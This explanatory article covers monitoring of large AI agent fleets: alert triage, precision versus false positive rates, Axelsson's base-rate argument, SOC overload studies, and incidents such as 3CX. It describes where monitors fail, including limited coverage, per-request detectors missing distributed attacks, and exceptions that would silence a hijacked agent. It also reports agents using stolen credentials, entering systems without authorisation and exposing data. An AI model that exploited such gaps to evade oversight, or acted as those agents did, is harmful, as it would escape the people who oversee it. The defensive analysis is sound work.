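# Alert volume, false positives and automated response in large deployments of AI models and agents

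## How an alert about an AI agent is produced and handled

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to read files, run commands, browse the web or send messages while it works through a task. Companies now run too many agents for staff to watch them all, so automated detectors do most of the monitoring. A detector is any rule, statistical model or AI model that marks activity as suspicious. An alert is a mark that is sent to a person or another system for examination. Almost all agent activity is harmless, but detectors wrongly flag some of it, so a large deployment can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Somebody then has to decide which alerts to read, which to drop and which to act on before anyone has read them. Teams that protect ordinary computer networks have had the same problem since at least 2000.

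An organisation's fleet is all the models and agents that it runs and must watch together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published figures for part of its fleet. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026 on the company's most-used internal platform, and that monitoring software analysed more than a billion of their decisions that month. That is more than 370 decisions a second on average.

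### From log entry to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a company asks a coding agent to fix a failing test. All of the agent's work on the task, including its reasoning, tool calls and outputs, is one run (also called a trajectory, session, episode or rollout). Halfway through, the agent opens a file where a developer keeps the access keys to the company's cloud account, though it has no obvious need for them to do the task.

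The software around the agent logs this tool call, recording the time, the agent, the command, the file path and perhaps the reasoning just before it. Later stages can't recover what the log leaves out, but complete logs are expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, give the example of a bank whose agents sign up new clients. They argue that keeping every model call, reasoning step and tool call would cost the bank an impractical amount, and that even if the bank paid, the data would be spread among several parties that do not share it.

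Next a detector scores the log entry. The detector might be a one-line rule that fires whenever an agent opens a file with that name. It might instead compare the call with a behavioural baseline, a statistical record of what this agent normally does, or it might be a second language model that reads the run and returns a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.8 and the company has set its threshold at 0.7, an alert opens. A threshold of 0.9 would prevent this alert, but it would also prevent many false alarms.

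Shapton, Hanify and Pezzino describe the next stages at the data company Databricks in *Scaling Security Alert Triage With Specialized Agents on Databricks*. The alerts come from all of the company's systems, but one about a coding agent could be handled the same way. Every alert goes into one central table. Simple programmed checks then discard alerts that match known harmless patterns, such as a service account (an account that belongs to a program, not a person) doing its usual work. These checks remove 30 to 95% of alerts, depending on the source. Software then supplements the remaining alerts with the same user's recent alert history, related activity and any information about an address from threat databases. Triage, the first sorting, uses this evidence to decide whether to escalate, monitor or close each alert. Only escalated alerts become tickets for a human analyst.

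In the coding agent example, no filter matches the alert. The added context shows that the agent had never opened that file before and that it contacted an unfamiliar address twenty seconds later. Triage escalates the alert, and the ticket reaches the security operations centre (SOC), the team that receives, sorts and answers an organisation's security alerts. A responder there reviews the run and either closes the alert or contains the agent, for instance by pausing the run or revoking the keys.

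The responder's verdict then goes back to whoever maintains the detector. According to *Reduce time to response with classification* (Saban, 2022), Microsoft uses the labels its customers put on their alerts to learn how good its detections are. At Databricks, an analyst who disagrees with an escalation labels the ticket a false positive, and the team uses that label to tune the system.

Analysts label only the tickets that reach them, so their labels identify false alarms but not real attacks that triage closed by mistake. Shapton and colleagues plan to have analysts also label alerts that the system did not escalate. This would help identify those missed attacks, but not harmful activity that never raised an alert.

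### Counting right and wrong alerts

If the coding agent really was stealing the keys and the detector marked its run, the result is a true positive. Theft without a mark is a false negative, or miss. A mark on a run with an innocent explanation is a false positive, and an innocent run that passes unmarked is a true negative. Here is an invented day in a fleet that completes 100,000 runs:

| | Harmful runs | Harmless runs | All runs |
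|---|---|---|---|
| Detector marked the run | 80 (true positives) | 999 (false positives) | 1,079 |
| Detector did not mark it | 20 (false negatives) | 98,901 (true negatives) | 98,921 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Five measures come out of this table.

- The base rate is the share of all runs that are truly harmful: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless runs that the detector marks: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
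- Recall is the share of harmful runs that the detector marks: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of alerts that are true: 80 of 1,079, or about 7%, if every mark becomes an alert. Some sources call it positive predictive value.
- The flag rate is the share of all runs that the detector marks, rightly or wrongly: 1,079 of 100,000, or about 1.1%.

In the table, about 93 alerts in 100 are wrong even though the false positive rate is only 1%, because there are so many harmless runs. People often confuse the false positive rate with precision and assume that a 1% rate means 99 alerts in 100 are correct.

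Research papers on AI monitors often report the share of misbehaviour missed instead of the share caught. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well language models spot misbehaviour by other models, uses a miss rate, FN/(TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall, and a false alarm rate, FP/(TN + FP), which is the same as the false positive rate. TP, FP, TN and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Across the 22 models tested as monitors, fewer misses consistently came with more false alarms.

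Their test set pairs each of 1,505 examples of misbehaviour with a harmless answer to the same task, so the base rate is 50%. This doesn't affect their two measures, because each uses only one column of the table. Precision uses both columns, so a precision measured on this test set would not hold in a real fleet. With the same recall and false positive rate, the detector in the table would reach a precision of about 99% on an evenly split set.

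Recall cannot be computed outside a test set, because nobody knows how many harmful runs the detectors missed. Companies therefore use a stand-in, such as agreement with another detector. Since June 2026 Anthropic has had Claude assess, right after a reply, whether the conversation involves harmful activity. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* reports that on the model Claude Fable 5 this self-assessment found 78% of the potentially harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The 78% does not account for harmful conversations that both detectors missed, so true recall could be lower.

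### Per call, per run, per agent, per day

Every measure above needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change the figure enormously.

Suppose each run in the table consists of 50 tool calls and the detector scores every call separately. If the false positive rate is 0.02% per call, a harmless run has about a 1% chance of receiving at least one false mark (1 − 0.9998⁵⁰ ≈ 0.01). The same detector's false positive rate can therefore be reported as 0.02% or 1%, depending on whether calls or runs are counted. If each agent completes 20 runs a day, about 18% of harmless agents will receive a false mark daily, and the fleet will have at least one practically every day. These figures assume that errors are independent. Real errors probably cluster, since an agent that does one odd-looking thing is likely to do it again, and then the same number of false marks falls on fewer runs and fewer agents.

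Recall per run also rises with the number of harmful calls. If an agent misuses stolen keys in three separate calls, the detector has three chances to catch it. With a recall of 40% per call, and again assuming independence, the detector would catch about 78% of such runs.

A detector that examines requests one at a time may miss an attack spread across many of them, because each request may look harmless on its own. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. For business customers, Anthropic adds a layer of monitoring that looks for patterns across requests and groups them into a case, which a customer's security team can load into its own alert system. Such an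 attack may therefore count as one harmful operation even if none of its requests is counted as harmful.

Published rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. Anthropic's monitor blocked one in 47,000 agent decisions in August, about 0.002%. At OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, a monitor covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, and about 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The software vendor Codenotary, whose figures appear in Techzine's *New AI runtime risks demand large-scale AI runtime telemetry*, says that about 7% of the agent interactions it watches trigger a detection. That is some 3,000 times Anthropic's rate, but it is not evidence that agents at Codenotary's customers behave worse. Anthropic's figure counts blocked decisions, while Codenotary's detections include operational oddities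 such as an agent using too many tokens (the fragments of text in which providers measure and bill use). None of the three figures is a false positive rate, because none comes with a count of the blocks, alerts or detections that were wrong.

Even one company's figures can be hard to reconcile. Anthropic also runs an offline monitor, which examines activity afterwards. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts its rate at one to two cases per 1,000 without specifying the unit. Mint reports roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week. If the rate is per transcript, there must be 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Anthropic counted about 230 million decisions a week, so each transcript would contain only two to five, very few for an agent doing engineering work. If the rate is per decision, 230,000 to 450,000 decisions are flagged a week,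 or two to five for each flagged transcript. The second reading seems more plausible, unless the offline monitor covers much more traffic than the platform on which Anthropic counted decisions.

### Three kinds of unwanted alert

An alert can waste a responder's time even when the detector isn't faulty, and the remedy depends on what went wrong. Sentinel, Microsoft's system for collecting and handling security alerts, requires users to choose a reason when they close a case. The options include "false positive" for incorrect alert logic, "false positive" for incorrect data, and "benign positive" for activity that was "suspicious but expected". Users can also choose "undetermined", and those cases count as neither true nor false positives when precision is calculated later.

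In the example of the coding agent, the detector would be wrong because of bad logic if the file held dummy keys for practice and the rule had matched on the file name alone. It would be wrong because of bad data if the log had listed another program's action as the agent's. In both cases, an engineer would have a fault to fix.

Now suppose the agent's job was to deploy software to the cloud, and it needed the real keys to do so. The detector was right that an agent had opened a credentials file, but the company had permitted it. Such an alert is called a benign positive. Microsoft lists common cases, including automated accounts whose normal work looks suspicious and security scans that the organisation itself ordered. Many of OpenAI's roughly 1,000 moderate alerts were also benign positives, since they came from internal red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke misbehaviour to test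 the defences. The columns of the table above are "harmful" and "harmless", so a benign positive counts there as a false positive. A company that counts benign positives as true positives will report higher precision for the same detector.

Analysts usually stop alerts about permitted behaviour by adding an exception, but an exception can also hide an attack. One that silences every alert about the deployment agent and its keys would also silence the alert if an attacker hijacked that agent. In Sentinel, an exception that an analyst adds through an automation rule expires after 24 hours by default, to reduce the chance of missing real attacks. Microsoft also recommends narrow exceptions that apply only when two attributes, such as a particular user and a particular address, occur together.

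A coding agent caught in a retry loop might open the same file 40 times and raise 40 correct alerts about one event. Sentinel groups related alerts into an incident, which Microsoft describes as a case file for a specific investigation. Grouping reduces the number of items to review and also changes the measured precision. If the agent was in fact stealing data, and 10 unrelated events each raised a false alarm, precision is 80% (40 of 50) when counted by alert and 9% (1 of 11) when counted by incident.

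### Checking before an action and reviewing after it

In the invented case, the alert appeared after the agent had opened the file. A company can also run the detector before the action, so that the tool call waits for the result. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic screens every action on its main internal platform before the agent carries it out. The check usually takes seconds. It can prevent harm outright, but it can use only information about what has happened so far, and a false positive delays legitimate work. Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that one set of real-time classifiers can also add more than 20% to the cost of running a model.

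The check can also involve the user. Claude Duet, an Anthropic agent that does errands for subscribers while they are away, asks the user before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a message that might be sensitive. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) describes a second, automated check that compares each action with the user's intent and runs outside the model doing the task, so that instructions hidden in a web page cannot tamper with it. Some actions, such as trading securities, are forbidden even if the user approves them. Anthropic concedes that "too many requests teach people to tap through them", so unnecessary requests make users more likely to approve later ones without reading them.

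Review after an agent has acted can use more information, because it can cover a whole run or several runs together. A false positive at this stage takes time to read but doesn't stop anyone's work. Anthropic's offline monitor flags roughly 100,000 transcripts each week, and further automated review passes about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people. The drawback is delay. Srikumar and Nguyen note that in March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. Later review can shorten such an exposure but cannot undo it. OpenAI's monitor of coding agents also reviewed actions after they happened, though SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a shorter delay could eventually allow checks beforehand.

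Anthropic judges its own monitoring by coverage (how much activity passes through a monitor), latency (how long after an action the check happens, if it isn't done beforehand) and escalation rate (how much the monitor sends on for closer examination). Coverage is the easiest to overlook, because activity outside it raises no alerts. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic, and that traffic included the incidents in which Claude models entered real systems without authorisation during cybersecurity tests. A detector with 80% recall, applied to a random 0.2% of runs, would find about 16 of every 10,000 harmful runs.

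## False alarms in security monitoring, 2000 to 2024

### Axelsson's base-rate argument

An intrusion detection system searches logs and network traffic for signs of an attack. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that such a system's usefulness depends mainly on how rarely it raises a false alarm, and much less on how many attacks it catches. His argument is a short probability calculation that applies to any detector of rare events.

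Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N events, bN are harmful, and the detector marks rbN of those. The remaining (1 − b)N are harmless, and the detector marks f(1 − b)N of those. Precision is the number of true marks divided by the number of all marks, and N cancels:

precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

This is Bayes' theorem, which converts the probability of an alarm given an intrusion into the probability of an intrusion given an alarm. When harmful events are rare, 1 − b is nearly 1, so the share of alerts that are true depends almost entirely on how large f is compared with rb. About half of the alerts are true if the two are equal, and about one in 100 if f is 100 times as large. Axelsson illustrates this with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has about a 1%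 chance of being ill. Most people guess far higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, which is the base-rate fallacy named in his title.

Axelsson then imagined a small computer site with a few dozen workstations, about two dozen users and one security officer who probably had other duties. The machines wrote 1,000,000 audit records (log entries) a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so b was 0.002%. With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is 66%. Cutting recall to 70% lowers precision only to 58%. But if the false positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, precision falls to about 2%, even with perfect recall. He concluded that a detector at such a site would need a false positive rate below 1 in 100,000 events.

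That requirement depends on both the formula and how many false alarms a person will tolerate, and Axelsson had no experiments on security staff to draw on. He assumed that the officer could cope if about half of the alarms were false, although studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships suggested that most people would have lost faith in the device by then. His site had 100,000 events a day, each made up of ten records, so a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced about 100 false alarms a day. One person might just be able to check that many, but he expected that after a while nobody would care when the alarm went off. He cites a 1948 source that advised intruders to tackle an alarm system while the building is in normal use, because the guards are accustomed to false alarms then.

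Few detectors of the time met his standard. Anomaly detectors, which flag unusual behavior by a user or machine, had false positive rates at least ten times too high in the tests he could find. Some signature detectors, which look for the known patterns of particular attacks, came close. But the largest of those tests used simulated traffic, and recall fell sharply on attacks that were new to the detectors.

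Axelsson admitted that his base rate was a guess and that his fixed unit of ten records suits a quick attack better than a slow one. An intruder who uses a stolen account for weeks leaves many more traces, which give a detector many more chances to catch the intruder. The argument still holds for any base rate as low as his, and he expected base rates to fall because faster computers would produce more log data without attracting proportionally more intruders.

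### A fleet of a million runs

The same formula gives the workload for a large fleet of AI agents. Suppose a company's agents complete 1,000,000 runs a day, 10 of them harmful, and a detector with 90% recall catches 9 of those 10. The table shows how many harmless runs the detector also flags, and how long people would need to read every alert at ten minutes each.

| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Hours of review a day |
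|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% | 1,670 |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 |
| 0.01% | 9 | about 100 | 8% | 18 |
| 0.001% | 9 | about 10 | 47% | 3 |

The company would need about 209 people reviewing alerts eight hours a day in the first row, but only two or three in the third. Raising recall from 90% to 100% would add one true alert a day and barely change the workload.

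Small test sets can't establish rates this low. If a detector makes no mistakes on n harmless examples, a tester can conclude with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is below about 3/n. The 1,505 harmless answers in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, for instance, could at best show a rate below 0.2%. To confirm the 0.001% in the last row, a tester would need about 300,000 harmless runs with no false positives, and those runs would have to resemble the company's real traffic.

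### When an alert is worth reading

Low precision doesn't by itself make an alert worthless. Suppose that reviewing one costs c, that the harm behind a true alert would cost the company L, and that a response averts a share a of that loss. If the alert is true with probability p, a review saves paL on average and costs c. It is worth doing when

p > c/(aL)

If a review costs $15 (ten minutes at $90 an hour) and responding to a true alert averts 60% of a $50,000 loss, the response saves $30,000. The company should therefore review any alert with more than a 15 in 30,000 chance of being true, which is 1 in 2,000, or 0.05%.

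All four rows of the table meet that threshold on average. Reading the 10,009 alerts in the first row would cost about $150,000 a day and prevent about $270,000 of losses. On these figures, the company should hire the 209 people, even though more than 99.9% of the alerts they read would be false. Axelsson's limit of one false alarm in every two alerts was about a thousand times stricter because he was estimating how many false alarms a person can tolerate, rather than the value of a review.

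In practice the two limits are connected. The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every true alert they see. If tired reviewers recognise only half of them, the saving halves, the threshold doubles to 0.1%, and the detector in the first row no longer saves enough to cover the cost of its reviews. People who have just closed a thousand false alarms in a row may well recognise fewer than half.

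The loss is also hard to estimate. If the worst runs could cost $5 million instead of $50,000, the threshold drops to 0.0005%, and almost any alert is worth ten minutes of investigation. Precision is an average over very different alerts. An agent that opens a credentials file and then contacts an unfamiliar address is a better candidate for investigation than one that only opens the file. A company should therefore estimate p for each alert, or at least for each type, and close those below the threshold.

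The formula covers only the decision to read. Stopping an agent's work has other drawbacks and needs its own threshold. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research paper, addresses the same problem. Acting on every signal is expensive when most are false, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times as a compromise.

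### When alerts arrive faster than people can read them

The threshold is also workable only if someone is free to review the alerts. Ten analysts working eight hours a day can review 480 alerts at ten minutes each, but the detector with the 1% false positive rate produces 10,009 a day. If the analysts take alerts in order of arrival, the backlog grows by about 9,500 a day. An alert that arrives at the end of the first day waits almost 20 days, and one that arrives at the end of the first week waits more than four months. True alerts wait as long as false ones because nobody can tell them apart before review.

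If the analysts read 480 alerts at random each day, they find a true one about every two days. The detector still has a recall of 90%, but the company discovers only about 4% of its harmful runs.

Waits grow long well before alerts exceed capacity, because alerts come in bursts. If alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely around their average, a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait as ρ/(1 − ρ) times the average review time, where ρ is the share of capacity in use. The detector with the 0.01% rate produces 109 alerts a day. If one desk, staffed around the clock, can handle 144 a day, the average wait is about half an hour. At 137 alerts a day, only a quarter more, the average wait is over three hours, and above 144 there is no stable average.

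A late response averts less of the loss, so an older alert needs a higher chance of being true to justify a review. If a response after three weeks saves only 2% of the $50,000, a $15 review is worthwhile only if the alert has at least a 1.5% chance of being true. Most alerts in an old backlog would fall below that threshold. It can therefore make sense to discard old alerts and read new ones in order of estimated value, as many security teams in effect do when they sort by severity.

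### What overload did to security teams

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is the best-known study of the people who read alerts. It surveyed 20 practitioners and then interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres, mostly in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produce false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming. Respondents who received more than 100,000 alerts a day worked at large organisations with fewer than 20 analysts.

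The 99% in the title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". This was an estimate made in conversation, and other participants' estimates varied. One reported that 1 in 100 of the alerts investigated was a real threat, and another that 50 in 200 were legitimate. The researchers also concluded that most of the supposed false positives were benign triggers, which Microsoft calls benign positives. One analyst described a customer that sells a product called a "drop table". Because "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use, every sale set off an alarm for an attack on the database. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, since real attacks would match it too.

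This distinction may explain a disagreement in the research. For *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed 18 SOC members, who complained about the volume of alerts but did not regard false positives as a major problem. If people reserve "false positive" for a faulty detection, both findings can be right. A better detector would also help less than one might expect, because much of the workload consists of correct detections of permitted activity. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) draws a compatible lesson from Axelsson's argument, that researchers should analyse false positives as carefully as true positives.

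Incentives made the load worse. Some of the SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited work for outside customers, and analysts there said they pass on doubtful alerts for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. Poor communication also added to the load. One team spent time investigating a large amount of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and even the networking team at the next desks did not know what was happening.

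In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), Yang, Chen and colleagues counted alerts at the nine-person SOC of the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) in Illinois. Its network monitor raised about 115 million alerts over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. From December 2020 to July 2022, after the SOC had improved its rules, the average was still about 25,000 a day. Software automatically blocked the source of 45% of them, which left about 13,800 a day. If all nine people had worked an eight-hour shift every day and done nothing but review these alerts, they would have had 19 seconds for each. These figures exclude alerts from other security tools, which the researchers couldn't see.

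They sorted the 14.4 million alerts of that later period by cause:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Attack attempts that failed | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The 0.01% amounts to 1,114 alerts. A single break-in to a database server in November 2021 raised 1,101 alerts, so it seems to account for nearly all of them. The share of useful signals would be far smaller if counted by attack instead of by alert.

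The same break-in also shows that overload is only part of the problem. A month before the compromise, the attacker scanned the network on five separate days, which produced five alerts that nobody had reason to pick out. The monitor raised no further alert until after the compromise, at 3:44 in the morning, when the captured server began scanning other computers. An analyst cut the server off at 7:11. Of the 11 successful attacks in the study period, 4 left no trace in the network alerts, so analysts could not have caught them by spending more time reading alerts.

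The centre's records show that staff discovered most past attacks during office hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 in the morning, although more attacks began outside those hours than during them. The SOC operates around the clock, with fewer people at night. Two-thirds of attacks were discovered on the day they began. Yang and colleagues can't say how much of the remaining delay came from backlogs and how much from thin night staffing. They also stress that a research centre with a deliberately open network isn't a typical company.

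People also misjudge some of the alerts that reach them. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees judged 83% of the alarms correctly but could rarely give a correct reason. The percentage is rough because the study covered only 12 people at one SOC, but it seems unrealistic to assume that a reviewer will always recognise a true alert. The lack of correct reasons also matters when analysts' verdicts are used to tune detectors, since a correct verdict is hard to turn into a better rule without a correct reason.

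### What vendor surveys can show

Most of the widely repeated figures on alert fatigue come from companies that sell products to reduce it. *Every hour SOCs run, 15 minutes are wasted on false positives*, a blog post by the security software company Bitdefender, cites a survey by the Ponemon Institute and Devo, which sells a security data platform. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports a survey of hundreds of practitioners by Vectra, which sells threat detection. Respondents said that false positives were burning them out and letting real threats through.

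Such surveys are decent evidence that many practitioners feel overloaded, which agrees with the academic interviews. They don't reliably measure detector accuracy, because respondents don't label a sample of alerts, and some will count benign triggers as false positives while others won't. Time spent on false alarms is also a weak measure of overload, because it can't exceed the length of a shift, however many alerts arrive. Fifteen minutes an hour adds up to two hours in an eight-hour shift, enough for 12 ten-minute reviews, so a SOC that receives 12 alerts a day could report the same figure as one that ignores 10,000.

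The survey's figures for incident resolution times have a similar weakness. According to Bitdefender, only 22% of companies reported an average of hours or days, and about 42% reported months or years. At NCSA, staff noticed most attacks within a day but took 53 days on average to finish investigating them. NCSA's SOC could have fallen into either group, depending on how the respondent interpreted "resolve".

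### Fewer alerts, and what each method gives up

SOCs tried to reduce the load in several ways before language models became available to sort alerts. The most direct is tuning, in which analysts review past alerts, rewrite rules and adjust thresholds. Tuning trades recall for precision, because a narrower signature flags less harmless activity but also misses more variants of an attack. Several analysts in *99% False Positives* complained of broad signatures that vendors had written in a hurry to cover a new threat and never revised. Narrow signatures become outdated. For example, a rule that lists an attacker's internet addresses stops working when the attacker switches to new ones.

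Tuning also takes time from skilled staff, which overloaded teams lack. Later research therefore concentrated on sorting alerts after detectors raise them. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) reports the criticism that these are "end of pipe" solutions, since they accept a huge volume of alerts as given without changing the unspecific rules that produce them.

Suppression removes repeated or expected alerts. An exception can hide a real attack and, less obviously, suppression can lose information about attacks that are still reported. NCSA's monitor combined many scanning alerts from one source into a single summary and dropped the list of computers that the attacker had scanned. As a result, only about half of the alerts from the later period identified a victim. The researchers matched alerts against raw connection logs, which raised the number of known victim addresses from about 18,000 to 69,000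 and the number of alerts from 14 million to 49 million. About a quarter of those 49 million alerts still had no identified victim. The SOC deletes the connection logs after two years because of their size, so the missing details can't be recovered for older attacks.

Grouping keeps the individual alerts, but people review them only when several occur together. Many analysts trust these grouped alarms more, partly because they write the combining rules themselves for the network they watch. One version is risk-based alerting, a method from 2018 that became popular among users of Splunk, a widely used system for searching logs. Each alert adds points to a computer or user, and an analyst sees the case only when the total passes a threshold. A crashed PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic might each be innocent, but all three on one computer within a day could mean that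 malware is sending data out.

Adopters of risk-based alerting have claimed large gains, such as an 80% drop in alerts. A drop is useful only if it doesn't remove the true alerts along with the false ones, so Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested how well the method ranks true alerts above false ones. They used eight sets of labelled alerts from one company and four test environments. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen true alert scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Sorting by each rule's preset severity level averaged 0.72. A weighted combination of five signs, including severity, bursts of alerts and the variety of alert types on one machine, averaged 0.92 on data not used to set the weights.

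That is a good result for a method that needs little computing power, but it has two limitations. The best scores used alerts from both before and after the one being scored. With earlier alerts only, the average fell to 0.75, hardly better than sorting by severity. A SOC that wants the better ranking has to wait for later alerts, and an attack can proceed in the meantime. The test sets also had a much higher share of true alerts, between roughly 0.5% and 98%, than the 0.01% at NCSA. If a ranking let analysts skip 95% of false alerts but also made them miss 15% of the true ones, they would still face nearly 600 false alerts for each true one at NCSA's base rate. They may also never see an attack that raises just one low-scoring alert.

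Behavioural baselines can reveal an insider who abuses legitimate access, or an attack that no signature describes, but they raise false alarms when normal behaviour changes. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues about heavy traffic to an outside company that the customer had just bought, and about a network that fell silent on Fridays because the customer was probably in a country where people don't work that day. Axelsson warned that an intruder could also gradually train the system to treat illegitimate activity as normal.

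Rarity alone was an unreliable sign of an attack. When Uetz and colleagues scored alerts only by how rare their type was around the same time, the average result was slightly worse than chance. The method worked almost perfectly on one dataset in which attacks caused under 1% of alerts, but it ranked alerts almost exactly backwards on another in which a noisy attack caused 98%.

The last common remedy is scripted response. A playbook tells analysts which steps to take for each type of alert, and software can carry out some of those steps automatically. NCSA's blocking system cuts off internet addresses that match patterns its staff consider highly reliable. The SOC designed it to be conservative, and it handled 6.5 million alerts that would otherwise have gone to people. But about 39% of those alerts were benign triggers, such as scans by outside security companies. The most persistent source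 it blocked, active on 573 days, was an undocumented scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the system. Blocking a scanner does little damage, so the SOC could tolerate this error rate, but a script that removes files or shuts down servers would need a lower one.

### True alerts dismissed as false

Alahmadi and colleagues begin with the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Months earlier, Target had paid $1.6 million for a malware detector. The detector raised an alarm, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed it to the one in Minneapolis, which took no action. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that feature off. Such caution was common because SOCs that see many false alarms are reluctant to let software act on them.

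Ten years later 3CX, which makes software for internet phone calls, made the same kind of misjudgement, and this time the consequences reached the supplier's customers. The company had more than 600,000 of them. In March 2023 it was distributing a desktop app that attackers had tampered with. 3CX traced the problem to a bundled code library. The malicious code looked legitimate because it came inside the company's own signed app. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security relayed reports that the app contacted the attackers' servers and installed more malware, and that the attackers sometimes then operated the victim's computer directly.

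On 22 March 2023, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were seeing alerts from SentinelOne, a security product, about 3CX's internet telephone (VoIP) app. Goodin (2023) reports in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that the support team knew of the warnings for a week without acting. According to Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023), chief executive Nick Galea later said that 3CX had checked the app on VirusTotal, a website that runs files through many antivirus engines, and found no problem. The company therefore treated the SentinelOne alert as a false positive, which he called "not unusual for VoIP apps". A second check a few days later gave the same result. On 29 March, several security firms published their findings on the attack. In ITPro's *3CX CEO suggests state-sponsored hackers behind supply chain malware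 attack*, Galea dates the first report to that evening, which is hard to reconcile with the forum thread and his own account of the checks.

It was reasonable to suspect a false alarm at first, because signed updates from established suppliers are very rarely malicious. The mistake was to give the VirusTotal result so much weight. Engines that mainly recognise known malware would probably pass a new, purpose-built attack as readily as a harmless file, so a clean result should hardly have changed the odds. The lack of alerts from other products was also weak evidence. Elastic, another security company, found that the malicious code waited about seven days before its next stage, so some users would have seen no alerts during the first week.

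3CX also had an unusually large potential loss, L. Suppose that a proper investigation would have cost $10,000 and could have averted 60% of a $10 million loss, both low guesses for a supplier of that size. Investigating would then have been worthwhile if the probability that the alert was real exceeded a threshold of 0.17%. Even an alert that was 99% likely to be false would have justified more investigation than two uploads to a website.

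Palo Alto Networks' *The 3CX Supply Chain Attack* says that the company's product blocked the compromised 3CX update days before the public warnings, and that call centres stopped working and customers complained angrily. This is a vendor's account of its own success, so it warrants some caution. The company's researchers took almost a day to work out why the product had blocked a signed update, and in the meantime some organisations overrode the block. They had no explanation for the alarm and their telephones were down, so it looked to them like the false alarms they were used to.

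### Automatic responses that damaged whole fleets

People also had reason to make a habit of overriding blocks, because security products sometimes blocked legitimate files. On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent out a routine update that mistook svchost.exe, an essential Windows file, for a virus. McAfee's software quarantined the file on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3, and many of them restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. Administrators therefore couldn't send them a repair over the network and often had to fix them one at a time, long after McAfee had withdrawn the update.

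On 13 January 2023, an update to Microsoft's security software, Defender, caused a rule against malicious Office macros (small programs inside documents) to match harmless shortcuts. At companies that had set the rule to block, Defender deleted the shortcuts from desktops, taskbars and Start menus. The programs themselves remained installed, but many employees could no longer find them. Microsoft corrected the rule and published scripts that restored some of the shortcuts.

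An average false positive rate does not show whether many computers could fail at once. A rule that wrongly stops 100 of a million computers every day has a long-run rate of about 0.01%, and so does a rule that works perfectly for 27 years and then stops all million on a single day. A helpdesk can deal with 100 broken computers a day while the other users keep working, but when every machine fails at once, the tools and people needed for the repair may be unavailable too. The usual calculation treats errors as independent, but computers that run the same rule and receive the same update at the same time will make the same mistake together.

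Releasing an update to a small group of machines first limits this risk, but leaves the others without the new protection for a while. A new rule can also be set to only log its matches until it has a track record. In January 2023, companies that used this setting kept their shortcuts. In March, however, according to Elastic, its protection blocked the malicious 3CX code for customers who had set it to prevent attacks, while those in detect-only mode remained at risk of infection.

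## Screening traffic to chat models, 2023 to early 2026

Security teams usually receive an alert after something has happened, and a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. But a company with a public chat model often has to judge a conversation while the model is still answering. Nobody can read each message first, so the detector's result takes effect immediately, and a false positive means refusing a customer's harmless request.

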